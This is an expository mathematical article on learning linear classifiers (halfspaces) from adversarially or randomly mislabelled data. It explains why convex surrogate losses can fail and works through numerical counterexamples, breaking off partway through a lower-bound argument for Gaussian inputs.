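# Convex surrogate losses and the sigmoid-smoothed zero-one loss for learning halfspaces from wrongly labelled data

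## The problem: a linear classifier and labels that may be wrong

A linear classifier, which learning theorists call a halfspace, assigns an input to one of two classes according to which side of a flat boundary it falls on. Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958 was an algorithm for finding a halfspace, and support vector machines and neural networks build on the same idea. To train a halfspace, practitioners usually minimise a convex substitute for the number of mistakes, such as the logistic loss. This substitution does little harm when the labels are clean, but it can greatly increase the error when an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) proved that even with Gaussian inputs, every convex, monotone substitute can lead to an error that exceeds the best possible one by more than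 any constant factor. They also proved that ordinary gradient methods can get within a constant factor of the best error by using a smoothed count of mistakes, which is not convex.

### The task

An input is a vector x in R^d, that is, a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. Balcan and Haghtalab (2020), in *Noise in Classification*, take the example of a platform that must decide which social media posts are fit to publish. The numbers in x encode the author, the words and the hashtags of a post, and y records whether a moderator found it appropriate. A halfspace predicts

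h_w(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩), where ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d,

and the learner has to choose the weight vector w. A halfspace of this form is homogeneous, because its boundary passes through the origin. An affine halfspace predicts sign(⟨w, x⟩ + b) and may have its boundary anywhere. Most of the theory concerns the homogeneous case, and "halfspace" without an adjective means that one.

The labelled examples are independent draws from an unknown distribution D over pairs (x, y). The marginal of D is the distribution of the inputs x alone, without their labels. The zero-one loss of a prediction is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and its average over D is the misclassification error,

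err(w) = Pr[sign(⟨w, x⟩) ≠ y].

The smallest error of any halfspace on D, wrong labels included, is called opt, and w* is a weight vector that attains it. If opt = 0.02, even the best halfspace disagrees with 2% of the labels. The learning algorithm is given neither w* nor opt.

The difficulty is finding the halfspace that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, rather than getting enough data. Balcan and Haghtalab recall that with a sample of order d/ε² examples, the error on the sample is within ε of the true error for all halfspaces at once, so finding that halfspace would be enough. When every label is right, a linear program can find it by searching for a vector v with y⟨v, x⟩ ≥ 1 on every example. A few wrong labels can leave these inequalities without a solution, and the learner then has to choose which ones to give up.

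### Counting mistakes, and what people minimise instead

If w turns through a full circle in the plane, each of 1,000 examples changes sides twice, so the error on the sample is a step function with 2,000 jumps of size 0.001. Between jumps the slope is zero, so gradient descent has no information about which way to move w. In the plane one can try all 2,000 pieces, but in ten dimensions a homogeneous halfspace can split 1,000 examples in general position in about 5 × 10²¹ different ways, which is too many to try.

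Smoothing away the jumps would not make the error convex either. A convex function on all of R^d that is bounded above must be constant, because once it rises along a line, it must keep rising at least as fast. The error never exceeds 1, so it is convex only if all halfspaces have the same error. Likewise, any bounded approximation of the error is convex only if it is constant.

Balcan and Haghtalab say that learning from noisy labels is hard partly because the sign function is neither convex nor smooth. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) gives the same kind of reason for the common practice of training on a different loss from the one we care about. The usual replacement for the zero-one loss depends on the margin y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The distance from x to the boundary is the absolute value of the margin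 divided by the length of w. A convex surrogate is a convex function of the margin. Four common ones compare with the zero-one loss as follows, where z is the margin and a margin of exactly 0 counts as a mistake.

| Margin z | Zero-one | Hinge: max(0, 1 − z) | Logistic: ln(1 + e^(−z)) | Exponential: e^(−z) | Squared: (1 − z)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 5 | 4.02 | 54.6 | 25 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 7.39 | 9 |
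| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 9 |

*Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) describes margin losses as non-increasing functions that lie above the zero-one step. The hinge and exponential losses fit that description, so a small average hinge loss guarantees few mistakes. The logistic loss with a natural logarithm falls below the step for margins between −0.54 and 0. Dividing it by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 removes this dip without changing the minimiser. The squared loss lies above the step but rises again past margin 1, so a correct prediction with margin 4 has the same loss as a wrong one with margin −2. People still use it for classification, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026) lists it beside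 the hinge loss as a legitimate surrogate.

The main advantage of a convex loss is that every local minimum of the average loss is global, so a descent method cannot get stuck in a bad one. The margin is linear in w, so the average of a convex function of the margins is convex in w. If some vector w′ had a lower average than w, then every other point on the segment from w to w′, however close to w, would also have a lower average than w, and w would not be a local minimum.

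The top row of the table shows the drawback of convexity. By the ceiling argument above, a convex loss that is not constant must grow without limit, and a monotone one does so on the misclassified side. Under the exponential loss, one example at margin −4 counts as much as 54 examples on the boundary, whereas the zero-one loss counts it as a single mistake.

### Three ways for a label to be wrong

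How much that price matters depends on who or what produces the wrong labels.

In the mildest case, uniform random noise, every label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2. Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, suggest that such noise can come from annotators who answer without looking at the post. If they supply a share 2η of the labels, half of their guesses are right by luck, so every post has the same chance η of a wrong label, however clear-cut it is.

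Annotators who do look at the posts make more mistakes on some than on others. They might mislabel 1% of obvious posts and 30% of borderline ones. Massart noise covers this case. Each label flips independently with a probability η(x) that may depend on the input but never exceeds a bound η < 1/2. The model therefore excludes labels that become coin flips near the decision boundary. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) treats that case separately as "strong" Massart noise.

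Under adversarial label noise, an adversary who knows all the data can make any set of labels wrong, up to a fixed fraction of the total. For example, a spammer who controls 2% of the moderation labels could use them all to mislabel every post of one carefully chosen kind, leaving all other labels correct.

The last two models differ in whether repeated labelling helps. Suppose the same post is labelled a hundred times. Under Massart noise each label is more likely right than wrong, so a majority vote will usually recover the true label. Under adversarial noise all hundred labels may be wrong in the same way, and collecting more may not help. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that under Massart noise the true halfspace also has the lowest error, opt, and that any other halfspace w disagrees with it on at most a share (err(w) − opt)/(1 − 2η) of the inputs. With η = 0.3, an error one percentage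 point above opt means a disagreement of at most 2.5%. A learner that reaches opt has therefore found the true halfspace. This inference doesn't hold under adversarial noise, where the learner can only aim for an error that compares well with opt.

Each model contains the one before it. Uniform noise is Massart noise with a constant η(x), and Massart noise is an adversarial instance in which opt is the average of η(x). The adversarial model assumes nothing about the labels, which is why the literature also calls it the agnostic setting. It therefore also applies when nobody is malicious, for instance when the true rule is curved or when one acceptable and one unacceptable post have identical features.

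### Measuring error against opt

Since opt is the natural unit of error, we use the ratio err(w)/opt to compare errors. An error is O(opt) if this ratio stays below a constant C that is the same for every distribution under discussion and every value of opt. It is ω(opt) if the ratio grows beyond every constant as opt goes to zero. Ω gives a lower bound, so an error of Ω(opt·f) is at least c·opt·f for some constant c > 0. We say an error is "of order" some quantity when that quantity is both an upper and a lower bound on the error, up to constant factors.

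An error of 3·opt is thus O(opt). An error of opt·√ln(1/opt) is ω(opt), but its ratio to opt grows slowly, from 2.1 at opt = 1% to 3.0 at opt = 0.01% and 4.3 when opt is one in a hundred million. A guarantee with C = 1,000 is O(opt), but it is no better than a coin flip's error of one half until opt falls below 0.05%. The notation classifies methods by how their error behaves as opt shrinks, so a reader with a particular data set also needs the actual numbers.

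Published guarantees usually have the form err(w) ≤ C·opt + ε, where ε is a small additional error that the learner can reduce by using more data and time. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) gives a guarantee of this form for affine halfspaces.

### What the inputs may look like

Learning a halfspace under adversarial noise is intractable when the marginal distribution of the inputs is unrestricted. Balcan and Haghtalab cite a theorem of Guruswami and Raghavendra that finding a halfspace that beats a coin flip by any fixed amount is NP-hard, even when some halfspace is almost perfect. Positive results therefore make assumptions about the inputs, but never about the labels. Three families of marginals recur, all of them isotropic, meaning that they have zero mean and identity covariance.

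The standard Gaussian is the easiest case to analyze. Its density is proportional to e^(−‖x‖²/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotations leave it unchanged.

A marginal distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave. Examples include the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a convex body. A log-concave distribution need not be rotationally symmetric, but its tails decay at least exponentially.

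Diakonikolas and colleagues work with a wider family, which they call well-behaved. They fix constants U and R and a function t, project the marginal onto an arbitrary two-dimensional plane through the origin, and ask three things of the density γ of the projection:

- γ(x) ≥ 1/U whenever ‖x‖ ≤ R;
- γ(x) ≤ t(‖x‖) everywhere, where t itself never exceeds U;
- the integrals of t(‖x‖) and of ‖x‖·t(‖x‖) over the plane are at most U.

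Planes are enough because two weight vectors span only a plane, and comparing two halfspaces never involves more than that.

The lower bound on the density guarantees some data in every direction around the origin. Without it, two very different boundaries could classify every input identically, and no amount of data could distinguish them. The upper bound prevents the inputs from concentrating in a thin strip. If half of them lay in such a strip, a tiny rotation of the boundary could change half the predictions. The tail condition limits the influence of inputs very far from the origin, where the gap between two slightly different boundaries is widest. This condition is weak, since even densities that decay only like 1/(‖x‖ + 1)^(2+s), with s > 2, satisfy it.

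For the Gaussian, one can take R = 1 and U = 10.4. For isotropic log-concave marginals in general, Diakonikolas and colleagues give R = 1/9 and U = e·2¹⁷ (about 356,000) in their Massart paper, which uses a nearly identical definition. This value of U does not depend on the dimension, which is all the theory needs, but it is not a practical guarantee. The moderation example as it stands does not meet the definition, because word counts are whole numbers and so have no density.

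### From angle to error

Let u and v be the weight vectors of two homogeneous halfspaces, at an angle θ to each other. Both predictions depend on x only through its projection onto the plane of u and v. In that plane the two boundaries are lines that cross at the origin at angle θ, and the predictions differ exactly inside two opposite wedges, each with opening θ. If the marginal is rotation-symmetric, the direction of the projected point is uniform over the full circle, so

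Pr[h_u(x) ≠ h_v(x)] = 2θ/(2π) = θ/π.

Boundaries 1.8 degrees apart disagree on 1% of the inputs, whatever the dimension.

Under a well-behaved marginal the two density bounds take over the work of symmetry. Inside the disc of radius R the wedges have a total area of θR², and the density there is at least 1/U, so the disagreement is at least R²θ/U. For the other direction, use polar coordinates. The wedges hold a share of at most 2θ·∫t(r) r dr, while the integral of t over the whole plane, which is at most U, equals 2π·∫t(r) r dr. Together:

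(R²/U)·θ ≤ Pr[h_u(x) ≠ h_v(x)] ≤ (U/π)·θ.

The disagreement is of order θ. With the Gaussian constants above, the lower and upper bounds are 0.096·θ and 3.3·θ, and the exact value is 0.318·θ.

It remains to pass from disagreement to error. Write dis(w) for the share of inputs on which h_w and the best halfspace h_w* differ. Wherever h_w contradicts the label, either h_w* contradicts it too or the two halfspaces differ. Hence err(w) ≤ opt + dis(w). Wherever they differ, one of them must be wrong, because there are only two labels. Hence dis(w) ≤ err(w) + opt. In one line,

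dis(w) − opt ≤ err(w) ≤ opt + dis(w).

The argument assumes nothing about the noise, so it holds whichever labels the adversary corrupts. For example, if the inputs are Gaussian and opt = 1%, a halfspace 18 degrees away from w* disagrees with it on 10% of the inputs, so its error is between 9% and 11%. At 1.8 degrees the disagreement is 1%, and the error is between 1% and 2%.

There may be several best halfspaces under adversarial noise, but by the inequality any two of them disagree on at most 2·opt of the inputs. For a rotation-symmetric marginal, the angle between them is therefore at most 2π·opt, or 3.6 degrees when opt is 1%. The inequality also relates the error of w to its angle θ from w*. If θ ≤ C·opt, then err(w) ≤ (1 + C/π)·opt for Gaussian inputs. If instead θ/opt grows without limit, so does err(w)/opt. One can therefore prove that a loss works by showing that minimising it leads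 to an angle of order opt, or that it fails by finding a distribution on which the angle is larger.

We will say that a method works if it reaches an error of O(opt) + ε. We don't require opt + ε because researchers believe it takes too long to reach. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) supports this belief with a proof based on a standard cryptographic assumption.

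## What minimising a convex surrogate guarantees, and on what condition

Minimising a convex surrogate gives a halfspace with a low average loss, but that halfspace may still make many mistakes. A theory from the early 2000s explains when a low loss implies few mistakes. It covers nearly every convex loss in common use and assumes nothing about the noise, but it makes a strong assumption about the class of classifiers. Halfspaces trained on adversarially corrupted labels rarely satisfy that assumption.

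### One input at a time

Suppose first that the learner can give each input x any real score f(x), and predicts the sign of that score. For a halfspace the score is ⟨w, x⟩, but here f can be any function at all. Write φ for the surrogate, so that the loss on an example is φ(y·f(x)), and p for the probability that x has the label +1. Giving x the score s then costs, on average over its label,

C_p(s) = p·φ(s) + (1 − p)·φ(−s).

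The learner can choose the score at each input independently, so it minimises the total loss by minimising C_p separately at every x. The best prediction at x is +1 if p > 1/2 and −1 if p < 1/2. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) calls φ classification-calibrated if, whenever p ≠ 1/2, no score that is zero or has the wrong sign can bring C_p down to its lowest value.

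They prove that a convex φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) < 0. This condition is enough because the derivative of C_p at s = 0 is (2p − 1)·φ′(0). If p > 1/2, this slope is negative, so C_p is lower at a small positive score than at 0. Since C_p is convex, it is then higher at every negative score than at 0. The hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses have slopes of −1, −1/2, −1 and −2 at zero, so they are all calibrated. A negative slope on each side of 0 is not enough if the derivative doesn't exist there. The function equal to e^(−2z) for z ≤ 0 and e^(−z) for z > 0 is decreasing and strictly convex, but it has a kink at 0. At p = 0.4 its C_p is lowest at s = 0, which favours neither label.

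### From excess loss to excess error

Calibration also has a quantitative form. Let C*(p) be the lowest value of C_p. Predicting the less likely label at x raises the error there by |2p − 1|. At p = 0.7, for example, the error rises from 30% to 70%. The same mistake raises the surrogate loss by at least φ(0) − C*(p), because a score of the wrong sign costs at least φ(0). Expressed as a function of the increase in error θ, this minimum penalty is

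ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*((1 + θ)/2).

The function ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, so averaging over all inputs and applying Jensen's inequality gives

ψ(err(f) − err°) ≤ L(f) − L°,

where L(f) is the average surrogate loss, and err° and L° are the lowest error and the lowest loss that any function can reach. Tong Zhang had proved a similar inequality in 2004 under further conditions on the loss. Bartlett and colleagues also show that no larger function can replace ψ for all distributions.

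For the exponential loss, setting the derivative of C_p to zero gives the score s = ½·ln(p/(1 − p)) and the value C*(p) = 2√(p(1 − p)), so ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). At p = 0.7, the best score is 0.42, with an expected loss of 0.917, while any negative score has an expected loss above 1. If a learner gets within 0.01 of the lowest possible loss, the inequality guarantees an error within 14.1 percentage points of the best. To guarantee an error within one percentage point, the learner has to get within 0.00005 of the lowest loss. The hinge loss has ψ(θ) = θ, so an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees an excess error of at most one percentage point. This rate doesn't require convexity, since the non-convex loss 1 − tanh(kz), a smooth step, has the same ψ as the hinge.

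Under Massart noise, the losses with slower rates have a stronger guarantee. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) states that when the noise is at most η < 1/2, the excess error is at most the excess loss divided by φ(0) − C*(η). For the exponential loss with η = 0.1, the divisor is 0.4, so an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees an excess error of at most 2.5 percentage points, compared with 14.1 without the noise condition.

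This is a strong case for convex losses. A learner with enough data and a rich enough class of scores can minimise a convex loss by ordinary descent and approach the lowest error any classifier can achieve, whatever the noise.

### The condition on the class

The right-hand side of the inequality compares f with the best of all functions. If the learner searches only a class F, the excess loss splits into two parts:

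L(f) − L° = [L(f) − min over F of L] + [min over F of L − L°].

Optimisation can bring the first bracket to zero, but the second depends only on the class. With linear scores and the exponential loss, the second is zero only if ½·ln(p/(1 − p)) is a linear function of x or a limit of such functions.

The literature usually states the condition more mildly, as a requirement that the class contain a best possible classifier. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, call this correct specification and point out that it is hard to believe when the class is restricted for fairness or interpretability. Under adversarial label noise, the condition fails if the adversary fixes one label for every input and opt is above zero. The best possible classifier then reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, and has error zero, which no halfspace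 achieves.

Kitagawa and colleagues studied surrogate losses without assuming correct specification. They found that if the class restricts only the region where f is positive, and f may take any values that respect this restriction, hinge losses are the only surrogates that still lead to the best classifier in the class. When f takes only the values +1 and −1, for example, the hinge loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 2 for a mistake. This is twice the zero-one loss, so minimising one minimises the other. But the problem is no easier for halfspaces, because the functions whose positive region is a halfspace do not form a convex set, and minimising a convex loss over them is therefore not a convex problem. Requiring f to be linear restores convexity, but it also restricts the values of f, and then even the hinge loss has no general guarantee. For monotone classifiers, Kitagawa and colleagues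 found that the guarantee holds and that minimising the hinge loss is a linear program.

### Bounds for a restricted class

Zhong draws the blunt conclusion that consistency over all functions is not relevant to a learner who searches a smaller class. The alternative that he and his co-workers developed is the H-consistency bound, where H is the class. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, write it as

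err(h) − err*(H) + M₀₁ ≤ Γ(L(h) − L*(H) + M_L).

Here err*(H) and L*(H) are the lowest error and the lowest surrogate loss within the class H, and Γ is an increasing concave function. The two extra terms, M₀₁ and M_L, are minimisability gaps. Each gap is the lowest average loss that a single member of H can reach, minus the average loss from choosing the best member of H separately for each input. Both gaps are zero when H is the class of all functions.

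Mao and colleagues proved that the Γ in these bounds grows like a square root near zero for smooth convex losses with positive curvature at zero, such as the logistic and exponential losses, and linearly for the hinge loss. Smooth losses are easier to optimise, and *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) showed that they can also have a linear bound. The paper's losses are straight lines near the boundary and curve only further out. The exponential version is 2 − z for margins between −1 and 1, e^(1−z) above 1 and 2 + e^(−1−z) below −1. The pieces join with equal slopes, and the bound has Γ(t) = t. In a test on images with input-dependent label noise, a multiclass version beat the usual cross-entropy loss by 2.6%.

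The gaps remain in the new bound, and for halfspaces they decide what it is worth. A learner who has minimised the surrogate completely still knows only that err(h) − err*(H) ≤ Γ(M_L) − M₀₁. Now let every input have one fixed label, as under the adversary above. At any single x ≠ 0, some linear function predicts that label with as large a margin as one likes, so choosing a different function for every input brings both losses down to zero. Hence M₀₁ = err*(H) = opt and M_L = L*(H). Everything cancels, and the bound reduces to

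err(h) ≤ Γ(L(h)).

For the linear-core loss, the guarantee becomes that the error is at most the average loss. This already follows from the loss lying above the zero-one step, and the bound no longer involves opt.

### Four clusters on a line

A small example shows how bad the result can be. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, put all the inputs at four points of the real line:

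| Position x | Label | Share of the data | Under the rule "sign of x" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | ν/2 | wrong |
| −M | −1 | (1 − ν)/2 | right |
| M | +1 | (1 − ν)/2 | right |
| 1 | −1 | ν/2 | wrong |

The rule "sign of x" errs on a share ν. With linear scores wx, the average loss is

L(w) = ν·φ(−w) + (1 − ν)·φ(Mw),

and its slope at w = 0 is −φ′(0)·[ν − (1 − ν)M]. For the logistic loss φ′(0) = −1/2, so the slope has the sign of ν − (1 − ν)M. Let ν = 0.05 and M = 0.05. The mislabelled inputs contribute 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 to the bracket and the correctly labelled ones 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the slope is positive. Since L is convex, its minimum lies at a negative w, in fact at w ≈ −0.095. That halfspace predicts the opposite of "sign of x" everywhere and errs on 95% of the data, although opt is 5%.

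No other calibrated convex loss does better, because φ′(0) is negative for all of them and the bracket does not depend on the loss. Shifting the boundary does not help either. Replacing (x, y) by (−x, −y) leaves the data unchanged, so shifts of b and −b give the same loss, and by convexity a shift of zero is at least as good as both. The minimum average linear-core loss is 1.997, at w ≈ −1.05. The bound of the previous subsection therefore limits the error only to 199.7%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

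Each wrongly labelled point is 20 times as far from the boundary as a correctly labelled one, so it has 20 times the influence on the slope, and the 5% of the data with wrong labels outweighs the other 95%. The minimiser points the wrong way whenever ν exceeds M/(1 + M), so for any positive share of wrong labels one can choose an M small enough to make a convex loss fail. In this example a practitioner could notice the 95% error rate and reverse the sign of w, but that remedy does not work for the next construction.

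### What a margin buys

The example needs most of the data to lie close to the boundary, so Ben-David and colleagues also studied the case where it does not. They take inputs of length at most 1 and assume that some vector w of length at most B, with a shift if needed, has a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of the data. The inputs that meet this margin are at least 1/B from the boundary, on the correct side.

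If the good halfspace's scores stay between −B and B, its hinge loss is zero on inputs with margin at least 1 and at most B + 1 on the rest. The rest make up at most a fraction ν of the data, so its average hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's average hinge loss is no higher. Since the hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss, the minimiser errs on at most a fraction (B + 1)ν of the data.

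No convex loss can improve on this by more than a factor of two. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for each one there is a data set on which its minimiser errs on at least min{(B + 1)ν/2, 1/2}. Their construction has three clusters. To see it with numbers, let B = 10 and ν = 2%, and place

- 2% of the data at x = −1 with label +1,
- 10% at x = −0.1 with label −1,
- 88% at x = 0.1 with label +1.

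The score 10x classifies everything correctly except the 2%, where its hinge loss is 11, so its average loss is 0.22. The constant score 1 has a hinge loss of 2 on the middle group and 0 elsewhere. Its average loss of 0.20 is the minimum, but it labels every input positive and misclassifies 10% of them. The minimiser of the logistic loss puts the boundary between −1 and −0.1 and misclassifies both smaller groups, 12% of inputs in all. Reversing the labels given by either minimiser would raise its error to about 90%.

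The choice among convex losses matters much more when B is large. The table gives the errors that Ben-David and colleagues prove minimising each loss can lead to, and includes an example in which one label in 10,000 is wrong and B = 200. In this example, minimising the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 2.0%.

| Loss | Worst-case error is at least | With ν = 0.01%, B = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss | min{ν(B + 1)/2, 1/2} | 1.0% |
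| Logistic | min{ν(ln(1 + e^((B−5)/4)) − 0.32)/2, 1/8} | 0.2% |
| Squared hinge | min{ν(B − 1)²/128, 1/8} | 3.1% |
| Exponential | min{ν(e^B − 1)/(2(e² − 1)), 1/8} | 12.5% |

The bound for the logistic loss grows linearly in B, as it does for the hinge, and the general bound of 1.0% is stronger here. The bound for the squared hinge is quadratic in B, but its constant is so small that the bound proves this loss worse than the hinge only when B exceeds about 131. With the exponential loss, B = 20 is already large enough for about three wrong labels in a billion to force an error of 12.5%.

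All of these are worst-case results, and the exponential loss may do better on a given data set. They still rank the losses, which calibration cannot do because all of the losses are calibrated. The hinge guarantee is of order opt only when B is bounded. If the margin shrinks as opt does, the ratio of error to opt can grow without limit.

### Random noise is enough

So far an adversary has placed the wrong labels where they do the most harm. Long and Servedio showed in 2008 that convex losses can also fail under uniform random noise. They studied boosting, which builds a weighted vote over simple rules by adjusting one weight at a time to reduce a convex loss. Such a vote is a halfspace whose inputs are the rules' outputs.

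Four points in the plane, modelled on their construction, show the effect for the logistic loss. The inputs are (1, 0), (0.02, 0.1) and (0.02, −0.02), with the last counted twice. All four have the true label +1, and each label flips with probability 10%. The halfspace with w = (1, 0) gets every true label right, so opt is 10%. Minimising the expected logistic loss over all w, with no limit on length, gives w ≈ (2.45, 9.27). This w scores the first two points 2.45 and 0.98 but the repeated point −0.14, so it mislabels half the data and its error is 50%. Adding each point's reflection through the origin, with the opposite label, leaves this calculation unchanged and ensures that shifting the boundary doesn't help either.

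Noise does this by adding loss at high scores. With 10% of the labels flipped, a score s of the correct sign has an average loss of 0.9·ln(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.1·ln(1 + e^s), which is lowest at s = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and rises from there. To give the three small points a score of 1 through the first coordinate alone, w would need a first entry of 50, and the point (1, 0) would then have a score of 50 and an average loss of 5. Raising the second coordinate of w adds less loss. It increases the score of (0.02, 0.1) five times as fast as it lowers that of (0.02, −0.02), so the minimiser raises it far enough to give the repeated point the wrong sign. Without noise, the loss would keep falling as correct scores grew, and minimising the logistic loss would separate all the points.

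One can attribute this failure to the restriction to linear scores rather than to the logistic loss. Every input in this example has its true label with probability 90%, so a learner free to choose each score separately would give every point a score of 2.2 in the right direction and reach an error rate of 10% with the same loss. Zhong describes how Zhang and Agarwal (2020) repaired a related failure, which Long and Servedio reported in 2013, by minimising the surrogate over a larger class of piecewise linear scores. This made the surrogate consistent for linear models.

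Using a richer class helps with random noise, where the best possible classifier is the true halfspace and a richer class can find it. It helps less against an adversary, because a class rich enough to satisfy the calibration condition is also rich enough to learn the wrong labels. The learner may also need a linear rule for other reasons. The failure comes from combining a convex loss with linear scores, so a practitioner who is committed to linear scores can change only the loss.

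### Massart noise

Minimising a convex surrogate can also fail under Massart noise. In *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) consider distributions on the unit disc whose inputs lie at distance at least γ from the true boundary. They prove that for every decreasing convex loss there is such a distribution, with γ small and noise at most η, on which the minimiser over vectors w of length at most 1 misclassifies at least min{η/(8γ), 1/2} of the data.

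Because of that limit on length, minimising the logistic or hinge loss can fail even when every label is correct. The construction uses two inputs, with 75% of the data at (0, −0.1) labelled −1 and 25% at (0.5, −0.5) labelled +1. A halfspace with margin 0.05 separates them, but the logistic minimiser of length at most 1 tilts slightly to the wrong side of (1, 0) and mislabels the 75%. The second point is further out, so a small tilt changes its score five times as much as the first point's, and with such short vectors its score can't get high enough for its loss to level off. Without the limit, minimising the logistic loss would separate the two points.

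Noise enters only in the other half of the proof, which concerns losses that flatten quickly on the correct side, and that half has a gap. The proof shows that the gradient at the proposed minimiser (1, 0) is parallel to that vector, but not that it points in the right direction. For the steep hinge loss max(0, 1 − 10z) with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the construction gives (1, 0) an average loss of 5.3, whereas the zero vector has an average loss of 1. The conclusion that convex losses can fail under Massart noise does not depend on this step, at least for the logistic loss, because the four points above make that loss fail under uniform noise, a special case of Massart noise, with no limit on the vector's length.

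The contrast with Frank's bound is that Massart noise speeds up the convergence of convex losses over all functions but can make them fail over linear scores. This can happen even though the true halfspace is the best possible classifier under this noise and belongs to the class. So the class must meet a further condition beyond correct specification in the usual sense, which is that it contains the scores that minimise the surrogate over all functions, or scores close to them.

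Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a suitable convex surrogate does learn the halfspace when the noise is uniform and there is a margin, because the expected effect of the noise on each label is known in advance. Li and Zhang's *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2024) describes the negative results as applying to "one-shot" minimisation, and methods that solve a sequence of convex problems can avoid them.

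Every data set in this section is contrived, with inputs at only a handful of points, much of the data close to the boundary, and a few inputs far out where they have the most leverage. A well-behaved marginal rules out such arrangements. With Gaussian inputs, for example, an adversary can choose which labels to corrupt but not where the inputs are. This leaves the question of whether such regular inputs are enough to guarantee that the minimiser of a convex loss has error O(opt).

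## Why every convex loss falls short even with Gaussian inputs

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, even with Gaussian inputs, an adversary who controls only the labels can push the minimiser of every monotone convex loss to an error of ω(opt). The proof uses plane geometry and one inequality about convex functions. A simplified version also gives numbers for the shortfall, which is modest for Gaussian inputs and much worse for inputs with heavier tails.

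### One noisy distribution for all losses

It is convenient here to write the loss as a function of minus the margin, ℓ(t) = φ(−t), so that mistakes have positive t. The hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 + t) and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^t). The learner minimises

C(w) = E[ℓ(−y⟨w, x⟩)],

where ℓ is convex, non-decreasing and not constant. The theorem says that for the standard Gaussian marginal there is a distribution D of labelled examples such that, for every such ℓ, the minimiser of C has error Ω(opt·√log(1/opt)). Some log-concave marginals raise this to Ω(opt·log(1/opt)). With tails of order s > 2, meaning that the density in the plane falls like 1/(‖x‖ + 1)^(2+s), it becomes Ω(opt^(1−1/s)).

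For each value of opt, the adversary fixes the wrong labels before the learner picks the loss. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) restates a boosting result with the quantifiers in the opposite order: given a noise rate and a convex loss, there are three points on which that loss fails. Another convex loss might still work on the same data, and a learner could look for one by training with a dozen losses and comparing them on held-out examples. On the distribution D, this search fails whichever convex losses the learner tries.

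All calibrated convex losses also fail at once on the four clusters on a line, but those inputs are contrived. Ben-David and colleagues criticised earlier positive results for unrealistically assuming that inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere. That criticism is fair for a guarantee, but unusually regular inputs make an impossibility result stronger, because a failure on them is harder to dismiss.

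### Far-point noise

The original construction leaves every label within some radius Z of the origin correct and flips labels only beyond it. It does this in such a way that, in the calculation, the far labels follow a halfspace nearly perpendicular to w\*. Making the two exactly perpendicular simplifies the proof and improves the constants. Take two unit vectors w\* and v at right angles in the plane, and let

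- y = sign(⟨w\*, x⟩) if ‖x‖ < Z,
- y = sign(⟨v, x⟩) if ‖x‖ ≥ Z.

This simplified pattern will be called the far-point noise. A standard Gaussian in the plane puts a share e^(−Z²/2) of the inputs beyond Z. On every circle w\* and v disagree about half the points, so the share of wrong labels is

ν = ½·e^(−Z²/2), or equivalently Z = √(2 ln(1/(2ν))).

For ν = 1%, the radius is 2.80. Two percent of the inputs lie beyond it, and half of those have the wrong label.

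Now turn w away from w\* by an angle α towards v, with α at most 90 degrees (π/2). The near points make up a share 1 − 2ν of the data, and w gets a fraction α/π of them wrong. The far points make up 2ν, and w gets a fraction (π/2 − α)/π of them wrong. Adding the two gives

err(w) = ν + (α/π)(1 − 4ν).

Turning w the other way gives an error of ν + |α|/π. So if ν is below 1/4, w\* is the best halfspace and opt = ν. The remaining question is how far a convex loss turns w.

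### The turning force on a circle

Suppose the points on a circle of radius r are labelled by a halfspace whose vector makes an angle β with w, and let ρ be the length of w. A point and its reflection through the origin have opposite labels and hence equal margins, so we need only consider the half-circle labelled +1. With angles measured from w, this half-circle runs from β − 90° to β + 90°, and a point at angle ψ has margin ρr·cos ψ.

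If β grows by a small amount δ, the half-circle loses a sliver at one end and gains one at the other, and nothing changes in between. The lost sliver had margin ρr·sin β and the new one has margin −ρr·sin β. The average loss on the circle therefore rises by δ/π times

D(r·sin β), where D(t) = ℓ(ρt) − ℓ(−ρt).

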